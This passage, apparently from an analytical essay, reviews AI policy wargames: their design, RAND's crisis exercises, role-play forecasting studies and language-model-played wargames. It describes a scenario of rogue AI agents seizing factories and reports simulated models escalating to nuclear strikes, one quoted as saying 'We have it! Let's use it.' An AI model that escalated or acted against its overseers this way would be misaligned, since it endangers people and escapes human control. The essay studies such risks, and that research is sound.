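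This is more realistic than a contest between equals from the first round, but it gives the AI team the same problem the Public had. In a three-round game, a team that only watches the first round misses a third of the play. The length of the game may also decide who wins. Suppose the AI's strength is 1 in the first round and doubles each round after that, and the human teams can together resist a strength of 20. The AI reaches 4 in the third round, which the humans can easily resist, and 32 in the sixth, which they can't. Players would conclude that humanity copes well or that it is doomed, depending only on how many rounds they played.

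A hypothetical version with all three changes could take 4 hours 49 minutes, over three times as long as The Endgame and about as long as Intelligence Rising. This assumes that the game master takes five minutes to explain each of five kinds of actor, or 25 minutes in all, and that there are six rounds of 44 minutes. Each round has 20 minutes of discussion, 13 minutes for rulings (one minute per team) and 11 minutes to update the resources at ten seconds a number. Assistants who updated the numbers while the teams talked would cut the total to 3 hours 43 minutes, but somebody would have to recruit and train them.

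Simpler changes might fix much of what went wrong. A limit of one action per team takes one sentence to explain. The Public could also rate every government and company at the end of each round, which takes a minute or two, and a government with a low enough rating could lose its next action. The Public's three players would then have a decision to make each round, and other players would have a reason to talk to them.

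### Animal advocates among the great powers

A game in Warsaw in September 2025 raises the same question about weak actors. Sentient Futures, an organization that wants AI to go well for all sentient beings, brought together 19 leaders of the animal movement to test whether their strategies would hold up under rapid AI progress and international tension. The organizers adapted the AI Futures exercise and assigned roles by expertise. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media. The game had four rounds in three hours.

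The story began in January 2029, when China introduced Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned meat grown from cells. After the second, the players learned that American companies had developed AGI.

Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers cared more about whether chicken was cheap and available. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable and the government had them fired. Some animal groups lost their tax-exempt status. By the last round, the United States and China seemed close to a world war. The organizers concluded that great-power moves and fears about food supplies had repeatedly overridden the advocates' efforts.

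One participant was struck that an earlier run with an animal-welfare scenario had ended the same way. But both runs came from an exercise built around an AI race between the United States and China, so the repeated ending may reflect that starting point more than the real world.

How power was distributed also matters. A president can ban a product with one action, and unless somebody plays Congress or the courts, nothing slows the ban down. A campaign succeeds only if the facilitator rules that millions of consumers changed their habits. It also needs time, and a participant complained that normal movement strategies had no time to play out. Four rounds will favour actors whose decisions take effect at once.

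The design is defensible because governments are more powerful than charities, and a game that gave them equal influence would mislead the advocates it was supposed to prepare. The organizers also chose a fast timeline deliberately. Their result therefore supports the claim that public campaigns may be too slow if AI advances this quickly while great powers prepare for war, but it does not show how likely those conditions are.

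Some smaller events are more useful than the ending because people can examine the arguments they suggest without trusting the game's picture of 2029. When the EU refused Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. The EU in this game had something another actor wanted, unlike the idle team in The Endgame. Several governments also invested in alternative proteins because they feared food shortages, which suggests that advocates might gain more by talking about food security than about animals.

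The players' behaviour is also informative. One participant said that the animal organizations were woefully underprepared and doubted that anyone had done proper strategic planning. The facilitators' rulings did not cause this weakness, although leaders given a day to prepare might have done better.

The organizers could test how much the distribution of power mattered by running the same scenario with one change at a time. They might let a court delay the American ban by a round, or start two years earlier so that campaigns had time to work. If the advocates still failed, the result would be harder to blame on the rules. Each run would take 57 hours of the players' time.

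War breaks out in every run of Palmer's simulation, but the alliances differ with the students' choices. In one run, marriages between the royal families had almost united Europe's great powers when somebody assassinated a crown prince. The war probably recurs because of the goals and resources that Palmer gave the characters, while the alliances probably change because of the people playing them. Palmer can also compare the results with what happened in Italy after 1492, which nobody can yet do for a wargame about AGI.

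The organizers in Warsaw said that their game was not a prediction and that next time they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals. This would give advocates more practice at their own work, but it would also remove the game's clearest lesson, that governments under pressure might not think about animals at all.

### Data, education and fun

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* sets three aims for a successor to The Endgame: to collect data, educate the public and be fun. The reviewer admits that these aims arguably compete and is tempted to choose one, but hopes to achieve all three.

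The Public's coup shows how they can conflict. It probably made the last round more exciting, and players may remember it as a lesson about what happens when governments ignore their citizens. But it is nearly worthless as data, because the three players would have had much the same reason to start trouble whether they were bored or angry.

More engagement would have improved that data, since players with real choices in the first two rounds would have had less need to invent excitement in the third. So the aims support each other up to a point. They conflict when the designer wants to compare groups, because the random events that the reviewer would let game masters introduce keep a story lively but spoil the comparison.

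### Playing to win

The three aims conflict most directly over whether anyone should be able to win. The reviewer thinks an ordinary victory rule, such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, defeats the purpose of a game about a technology that might kill everyone. One alternative is to give each faction its own public victory conditions, but have everyone else lose if the AI meets its own. Players would have to cooperate against the AI while still competing with one another. The other is to have no victory conditions and see what happens, which seems more scientific to the reviewer but less satisfying to play.

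Written goals also help players who have never worked in government and may not know what a president would want, and they make it easier to compare groups given the same instructions. But they can prescribe the behaviour that the game is supposed to investigate. Contrary Research tells its American team to maintain the country's lead in AI. Players who race are therefore following their instructions, and giving up the lead in return for a treaty counts as failure, so an observer learns little about whether an American government would accept such a treaty.

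The same game gives every team four private scores from 0 to 100, which a language model updates after each round, and the highest combined score wins. A team that gains 12 points for a public promise will probably make more promises. By the sixth round, its players may have learned what the model rewards instead of what would work in diplomacy. They also know that the sixth round is the last, so they can break an agreement then without suffering for it later. Each team also has a secret objective, which everyone sees at the end. In the debrief, these objectives can explain decisions that looked irrational to the other teams.

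Military teachers have long worried about players who only want to win. War Room quotes a journalist who watched officers at the US Army War College in 1914 and reported that they played to gain experience and learn from their mistakes, not "to see who will win".

However, leaving out victory conditions doesn't stop people from playing to win. In Seedling Games' *Over/Under as a Cold War Game*, a player describes making up victory conditions and creating a character suited to achieving them. As president, the player set out to introduce democratic reforms, find the truth about a death and end threats to the state. The role still influenced these goals, since the player would probably have chosen others in another faction. But a real president's personality isn't designed to fit a plan. In an AI wargame, someone who wants to win the race might play a president with no doubts and no fear of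 losing an election, making the country look more decisive than it is.

A designer can at least make these private goals explicit by asking each player, before the first round, to write down what their actor wants most and what it would give up to get it. This takes about five minutes. In the debrief, the facilitator can then ask why a player abandoned one of those goals or sacrificed everything for it.

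### An hour and a half against six hours

If people learn as much from a short game as from a long one, most of these drawbacks are avoidable. One person who had played both said The Endgame took an hour and a half and an AI Futures wargame took more than six hours, and thought they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from each. If that is right, they learned at least four times as much per hour from the short game. The short game also reached more people in less total time, since 40 people playing for an hour and a half use 60 person-hours and 12 people playing for six hours use 72.

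But this is the tentative impression of one person, who did not say what they had learned from either game. The order of the games may matter, because someone who already knows how an AI race might unfold can follow a hurried game more easily and has less to learn from a second game on the same subject. The two games also had different players, rules and game masters, so the difference in length may not explain the result. And people can feel they have learned a lot from a vivid afternoon without being able to use any of it a month later.

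A fair test would randomly assign people to a short or a long version of the same game, with the same facilitators. Intelligence Rising would suit this because it has an abbreviated version, according to Axios. The researchers could test everyone before the game, just afterwards and three months later. Some questions should have checkable answers, such as which companies make advanced chips. Others should present a new crisis and ask for a plan. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which version each person had played.

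The researchers would need many groups as well as many people, because everyone in a session sees the same story and one good facilitator can raise all their scores. Ten groups of ten for each version would take about 750 hours of players' time, at three hours for the short version and four and a half for the long one. Even then, equal scores would be weak evidence about a 90-minute game, since the two versions differ by only an hour or two.

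Organizers with six hours could run one long game or four ninety-minute games with new roles each time. The short games would let a player see the race as a company, a government, an investor and the AI, while the long game would let the player live with the consequences of a single set of decisions. Comparing the two formats would hold total time constant, so a difference in what people learned could not come from spending longer on the subject.

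## RAND's Day After AGI exercises and the choice to play one government

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put 10 to 16 players on a single team, whereas The Endgame divided about 40 players into some 13 teams. RAND's players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which is made up of the president's most senior security advisers. They have two hours to discuss an AI crisis and recommend what the president should do. Nobody plays China, the AI companies or the AI itself, because RAND's researchers script their actions in advance.

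RAND used the Day After method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version set in a future conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies. The current series, Infinite Potential, is about AI. Rich Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is 13 or 14 players per session. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

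### Two turns of a robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

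An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve and which course of action it should choose from those its staff prepared. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate its real head. They need no preparation, and they can assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless the script specifies otherwise.

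The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The committee makes a new recommendation, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first one. In some sessions, the players also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

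Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former principals (holders of the most senior government posts), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Nine of the 12 people in the third session were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

A note-taker recorded each discussion. RAND's analysts used the notes to list seven questions on which players' decisions depended, seven capabilities players wanted and five plans, or "playbooks", they wished the government had. The analysts do not count how many players favoured each response.

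The main finding concerns attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond quickly to deter or prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be hard to mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so players wanted a much faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

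### A recommendation without consequences

The players' first recommendation does not affect the second turn. RAND writes both turns in advance, and Smith and colleagues describe no adjudication between them. A committee that wanted to shut down every delivery robot in the country would hear the same news a week later as one that wanted to send ships towards Taiwan. This is plausible within the story because the players only advise the president, who may have ignored them, but it means they never find out whether their advice was any good.

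The exercise only partly meets Perla's definition of a wargame, which requires decisions to affect events. It has the roles and facilitator of a tabletop exercise, but its outcomes are as fixed as those of a simple decision game.

Fixing the outcomes leaves more time for discussion. If the two briefings and the final review take ten minutes each, the players have 90 of the 120 minutes, or 75 per cent, for discussion. In the four-team game used to illustrate the time budget, discussion took up 45 per cent of the playing time, and the teams spent part of it negotiating with one another.

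RAND could give players' choices some effect by writing several versions of the second turn. If each turn had three likely recommendations, RAND would need three versions of the second turn and nine of the third. The designers would also have to decide in advance what each recommendation led to. With four groups spread over three versions, at most two would see the same second turn, leaving little to compare.

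### What a dozen people can work out about one government

In Intelligence Rising, the American team could use one of its two policy actions to shut down dangerous robots, and the facilitator would have a minute or two to decide whether it worked. RAND's players spent much of their time on how the government would carry out a shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from the private companies that own most such systems and from the foreign manufacturers that make many of the robots. Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case the attacker controlled the software.

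The players also wanted a list of critical infrastructure to disconnect first, but had only the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories. In one session, they realized that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organize a response. In two sessions, they argued over whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, since some players thought people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

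Most of this would probably not come up in a game with many actors. But how much of it is accurate depends on who is playing. A former deputy secretary may know what a department can do at short notice, while a junior analyst has to guess. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of the points but not which groups, so readers cannot tell whether the former officials had different concerns from the analysts.

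The players also had no budget, so they gave nothing up by asking for backup systems for hospitals, a team to analyse AI models and weapons to use against rogue agents. The resulting list is useful for deciding what to investigate but gives little guidance on what to buy first. The designer could learn more by giving each group enough money for only three of the seven capabilities and having it choose.

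### The same crisis for every group

A shared script lets a designer put different people in the same situation. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) used this to study disagreement. RAND ran their scenario six times. In it, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims it has already built AGI and asks for the government's support.

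Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how long the government had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. All six groups had received the same news, so the disagreement came from the beliefs players arrived with rather than from a die roll or a move in one of the sessions.

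The format also works in other countries. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran it once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

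The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks because they couldn't test the model independently. These problems came up in all three countries, so they are unlikely to be due to one country's bureaucratic habits.

But a problem can also come up in every session because the designers built it into the scenario. The European script made the government a sponsor of the company it had to restrain, so every Cabinet faced a conflict of interest. In Robot Insurgency, the designers withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss attribution, so it is unsurprising that all four groups did. Their reasons for caring about attribution are more informative, especially their view that the best responses to different attackers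 are incompatible.

The staff's courses of action may also have influenced the results. All four groups wanted to shut down digital systems, which the government in the scenario is already considering. Points that only some groups raised are better evidence of what the players themselves contributed. For example, one group worried about compromised telephones, and the script does not seem to have prompted this, since the other three groups did not discuss it.

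The script also varied slightly between groups. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions to sharpen the discussion, and RAND's 1995 exercise likewise went through six versions. This is a sensible way to develop an exercise, but it makes the groups harder to compare. If the fourth group discussed a question that the first had ignored, the reason may be that its members had more experience of government or that they received a clearer briefing.

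*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set, ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. With ten groups, a designer could start to compare how officials and scientists answer that question.

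### Bargains that nobody can refuse

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all four groups decided that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted the US and Chinese governments to set up a private channel in advance for discussing rogue AI. Because no one played China, no one could refuse, ask for something in return or accuse the United States of having built the agents. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, by contrast, a Chinese team that badly wanted a pause could not get Washington to agree to one.

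RAND's players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. A Chinese team might have tried to exploit it, perhaps at a time or place the Americans had not considered. The script contains a surprise, but RAND's researchers thought of it, and every group gets the same one. The designers could add a line in which Beijing rejects an offer of cooperation, but Beijing would then reject good and bad offers alike.

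The European exercise had a similar limit. In its second turn, another developer releases a model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards and with weights that anyone can download. The government then loses the influence it had over the technology through FlowGPT's developer, whether the Cabinet negotiated strict controls or did nothing. The officials learn a useful lesson, that controls on one company can quickly become irrelevant, but they don't learn whether their own controls would have worked. They also never face a company executive who offers a concession or hides a test result.

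RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising cite Edward Parson's essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* to explain why they use games. Avin and colleagues take from it several conditions that make role play suitable, including that the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties. RAND's exercise keeps this interaction between American departments but removes it between governments.

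### Imagining a rival and playing one

Whether this matters depends on how well people can predict a rival's decisions just by thinking about them. On this question, Avin and colleagues cite an encyclopedia entry by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, and the experiments appear in other papers.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, starts with a story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives wanted to know how rivals would behave in a new wholesale market, so they played the managers of competing generators. The results differed so much from what they expected that they ignored them. According to one of the company's managers, the role-play had predicted the rivals' behaviour correctly, and ignoring it was costly.

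To test the method, Green described six real conflicts with the names disguised. Participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Using only their own judgement, 290 people made 207 forecasts, of which 28 per cent were correct. Twenty-one experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, made 99 forecasts, of which 37 per cent were correct. Another 933 people acted out the conflicts in groups. The groups' decisions served as 158 forecasts, of which 64 per cent were correct.

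One of the six conflicts did not really involve parties responding to one another. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped it and added three more. One of the new conflicts was a 1975 dispute in which Syria was filling a reservoir on the Euphrates and Iraq, which depended on the river, was preparing for war. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

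| Conflict | Guessing | Novices' own judgement | Game theorists | Groups playing the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A company's investment in new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
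| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| A nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

In the Euphrates dispute, nine of the ten groups correctly had Syria release more water. The groups were students with no special knowledge of the conflicts, yet they predicted all eight more accurately than the game theorists did. The more experienced game theorists did no better than the less experienced ones. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be, the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for groups playing the parties.

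*Role Thinking* then tested the usual advice to put oneself in the other side's position. It asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom it counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to do this for nine conflicts. The postgraduates got 31 per cent of 101 forecasts right and the undergraduates 33 per cent of 107, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. Groups of novices who played the parties to the same conflicts got 60 per cent right.

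When RAND's players consider what Beijing would do, they do roughly what the naval postgraduates did. None of these experiments tested a dozen officials from one side talking for an hour, and such a group may do better than a person thinking alone. But the results give little reason to expect that more senior people would make up for the lack of a Chinese team.

The players' roles may also distort their judgement. Green describes an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave everyone the same material about a legal dispute and assigned half the participants to act as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. The two sides gave different estimates of a fair judgement, and each interpreted the material in its own favour. In the Principals Committee, every player reads the intelligence about China from an American point of view. The exercise could still show how the Treasury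 and the Pentagon interpret the same report differently, because it has players for both.

### From eight old conflicts to AGI

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he cannot show they are representative. The success rate also varied widely. Only 4 of 14 groups correctly predicted the outcome of the Dutch artists' protest, so a designer who ran that game once would probably have been misled.

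In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argues that biases in Green's original study favoured the game theorists, so role play's real advantage is probably larger than the study found. Armstrong had promoted role play himself and worked with Green, so he is not neutral. Even if he is right, a larger advantage in disputes about pay and takeovers would not show that role play works for AGI.

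All the conflicts had ended, and Green or Armstrong wrote most of the lists of possible decisions afterwards. Participants had between three and six options, one of which was more or less right. The designer of an AI wargame has no such list, and a government may eventually make a decision that nobody has thought of. Students can also imagine fairly well what a nurse or a football player wants from a pay dispute, but they have much less to go on when they play the AI or a president who has just learned that AGI exists.

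An AI wargame also involves a series of decisions instead of one. Suppose players have a 62 per cent chance of matching each real decision, as in Green's experiments, and the story depends on five decisions in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 9 per cent (0.62⁵). This figure is only illustrative, because some errors would matter little and others would make every later decision irrelevant.

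Green got much better results by combining groups. The most common decision among the groups playing a conflict was correct in seven of the eight cases, but this took between 10 and 22 groups per conflict. Few designers of AI wargames with human rivals can run that many. RAND can repeat its exercise often partly because it doesn't use human rivals.

The experiments therefore support having players act as rivals when a designer wants to know how the rivals might respond. They do not show that the endings of Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise are good forecasts.

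### Preparing without predicting

RAND's answer to all this is that its exercises do not need to forecast anything. Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. The government will more likely respond to one crisis after another, and it can use exercises to find out what it would lack.

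This is a good answer for the findings that do not depend on a guess about how Beijing would behave. If the government has no list of vulnerable infrastructure and no way to disconnect it, that is a weakness whether the next attack comes from China, criminals or an AI. So is a lack of backup systems for food, finance and health care.

It is a weaker defence of the findings that involve other governments. A private channel to Beijing helps only if Chinese officials use it in a crisis, and a threat deters an attack only if the other side believes it, so recommending either means making a forecast about China. The exercise can show that American officials would want such a channel, but testing whether it would help requires someone to play the Chinese government.

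Even the purely domestic gaps need checking. Two-thirds of the participants in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and some of the plans that players wanted may already exist in an agency that had no one in the exercise. RAND could ask the agencies, which would take fewer resources than running another session.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with changes. Some groups might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure, and others might receive a draft playbook to criticize. This would turn an exercise that explores a problem into what Bartels calls a game of alternative conditions. Running five groups of 12 that can identify the attacker quickly and five that can't would take 240 hours of players' time, half as much as ten runs of the AI Futures exercise.

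RAND could also add a rival government without making the exercise longer. In a group of 14, four people could play the Chinese leadership in another room, with their own facilitator and note-taker, and exchange messages with the Americans during each turn. The American committee would shrink to ten and represent fewer departments, and each group's second turn would depend partly on what its Chinese team did.

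RAND could instead preserve the comparison between groups by finishing all the American sessions first and then giving each committee's recommendations to several Chinese teams, ideally including people who know China's government well. With four recommendations and three teams for each, this would take 12 short sessions. The Americans could not respond, but RAND would learn whether different Chinese teams accepted the same offer and whether any did something no American committee had prepared for.

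Other exercises have gone beyond a single crisis or a single government. In spring 2025, the Canadian research institute CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, spent a full day on a range of AI futures (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, RAND's Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five tabletop exercises to study how businesses and civil society could help manage AI's risks, because they doubt that governments alone can do so in time. If they are right, a committee of American officials needs to know what both the companies and the Chinese government would agree to.

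## Wargames played many times by language models

A designer needs many runs of a wargame to show that an outcome is unlikely, though one run can show that it is possible. Suppose that no government nationalizes an AI company in five runs. If the true rate of nationalization were 45 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five runs (0.55⁵). The designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 45 per cent.

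| Runs in which the event never happens | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43, as in the study of Intelligence Rising | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Comparing two versions of a game takes even more runs. If a rule change raises the rate of war from 30 to 50 per cent, a designer needs about 93 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. At 48 hours of players' time per run, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, testing both versions would take almost 9,000 hours.

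These figures assume that the runs are independent. But three people facilitated the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, and if one of them always rules that nationalization fails, that person's later runs add little information to the first. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per facilitator and r, between 0 and 1, measures how similar each facilitator's runs are. If r were 0.2, the 43 runs would give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate would rise from 7 to more than 20 per cent. If r were 1, they would give only as much as three. Players who come from the same circles make extra runs less informative in the same way.

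### Experimental wargames

Designers can get more runs by simplifying a game so that many people can play it. In an experimental wargame, the designer uses a few actors and fixed rules, varies one condition at a time, and randomly assigns groups to the conditions. SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands) is an example from the University of California, Berkeley, and two American national laboratories. Three players each led an imaginary country, and members of the public could play online. The researchers varied the countries' arsenals to learn whether low-yield nuclear weapons make players more willing to use nuclear weapons at all.

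A similar game about AI might have one government and two companies that choose each turn between speed and safety. In half the groups, the companies would be allowed to inspect each other's systems. Enough runs would show whether inspection slows the race under those rules, but not that a real inspector would lack access to the right computers, because no player could raise that problem.

In the experiment in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Before the first of two moves, each team read that a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had much or little training. The president then used the weapon whatever the team advised, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, teams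 responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

Only China's attitude measurably changed what the experts did. But each comparison had about 24 teams on either side, enough to reliably detect a jump from 30 to 70 per cent but not a smaller one. So the weapon's accuracy may have had some effect on the experts that the results didn't show.

### How Snow Globe runs an open game

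Researchers can get far more runs by having language models play. How hard this is depends on the kind of game. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames from 2020 to 2025. Their review, *Shall We Play a Game?*, classifies games by how freely the players can act and how freely the referee can respond. In chess, neither has any freedom. Diplomacy gives it only to the players, the free form of Kriegsspiel only to the referee, and Model United Nations to both.

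Computers have long played games like chess well because a program can calculate the result of every move. According to Matlin and colleagues, few people had tried to automate games in which the players are free to choose any action and the referee is free to decide what happens. Automating these games requires a program that can read a plan in ordinary language and describe its outcome, which language models now make practical.

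Snow Globe is a program for games of this kind. Hogan and Brennen developed it at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. A game goes through these steps:

1. The user describes the situation and gives each player a persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist. A model in the role of referee, which the program calls the "control", can help write the scenario and suggest who should be in it.
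2. The program sends each player its persona, a record of everything that has happened so far, and a question about what it would do. The players do not see one another's answers. If the game involves secrets, each player gets its own incomplete record.
3. When several players form a team, each answers separately and the team leader combines the answers.
4. The control receives all the plans, with an instruction to weave them into a story of what happens over the next month, or however long a turn lasts.
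5. The program adds the story to the record and starts the next turn. Afterwards, the user can question the control about the game, for example about whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

A plan rarely mentions events that nobody in power ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks, so Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to the control's instructions. People can take over any role, including the control's, through a web page. A model plays a whole game of HAIWIRE, the short exercise about AI incidents, in less than a minute.

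The control sometimes repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans that the players never made. Hogan and Brennen accept some invention as necessary, since a control limited to known facts could not describe an imaginary future. But when the control makes up a plan for Beijing, it replaces a player's decision, which is worse than misjudging the result of one.

### Hawks, doves and pacifists

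To test whether players' personalities affect the story, Hogan and Brennen invented two countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that want the same province. They told "dove" leaders to avoid war at all costs and "hawks" to pursue their country's aims even if that meant starting a war. Each game lasted a single one-year turn, and the researchers ran each pairing of leaders 20 times.

| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Games with armed conflict | Plausible range for the true rate |
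|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 46–88% |

Two hawks clearly fight more often than two doves. It is uncertain whether a single hawk makes any difference, because the first two ranges overlap so much. Hogan and Brennen did not run the fourth pairing, with Azuristan as the only hawk, so the table cannot show whether it matters which country has the aggressive leader.

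Since the hawk's instructions mention starting a war, the experiment mostly confirms that the models follow instructions. This is still useful to know, because when Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan game with models, describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference to the team's actions. One possible reason is that they had a single model write a whole team's conversation, whereas each leader in Snow Globe answered separately. Another is that the hawks and doves received goals, while the pacifists received only a description. The studies also used different models and games, so the cause is unclear.

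### Models compared with experts

The Taiwan game is especially useful because both people and models played it. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each setup, using three OpenAI models, and compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models resembled the experts less, although their simulated discussions were better.

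With only 48 human teams, this comparison could miss a moderate difference, so a match is weak evidence that the models and experts behave alike. The differences it did find are more reliable. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose "hold fire unless fired upon" in the first move. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase weapons production.

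Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. Players made short statements, mostly agreed, and seldom responded to one another. Instructions to disagree more did not help. A designer who runs a game to hear how officials argue would learn little from such a transcript, even if the team's final choice resembled a human one.

Small changes in the setup also changed the models' choices. The president's orders were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When the researchers added these orders to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 did not, but it chose two of the hold-fire options less often.

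The length of the simulated discussion also mattered. The models chose more aggressive actions when they had to write a discussion before deciding than when they decided at once. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but all three models also took more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words of discussion per move, but they could reasonably have chosen none and reported less aggressive models.

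### Eight nations and one model

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), drew attention to the risk of models starting wars. In each run, one model played all eight imaginary nations. For 14 days of game time, each nation could take up to three actions a day and send any number of messages. The 27 kinds of action ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Each action changed figures such as military capacity by a fixed amount, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with 10 runs of each combination, for a total of 150 runs.

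Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike, so it took 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one strike. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model's average score was higher at the end of every scenario than at the start, though most of these increases were not statistically significant.

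GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a model from Meta, occasionally launched nuclear strikes even in the peaceful scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, but each had only 10 runs per scenario, so either might still launch one in up to 26 per cent of games. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of its actions, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

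The models in the study date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the study had one model play all eight nations, which would be a problem with newer models too. In every scenario, the nations tended to build up their armed forces. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models treated military spending as a source of security. If a model has that habit, all eight nations arm, and each then has seven rearming neighbours to respond to. An apparent arms race between rivals may therefore come from a single model's habit.

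### Deadlines and accidents in nuclear crises

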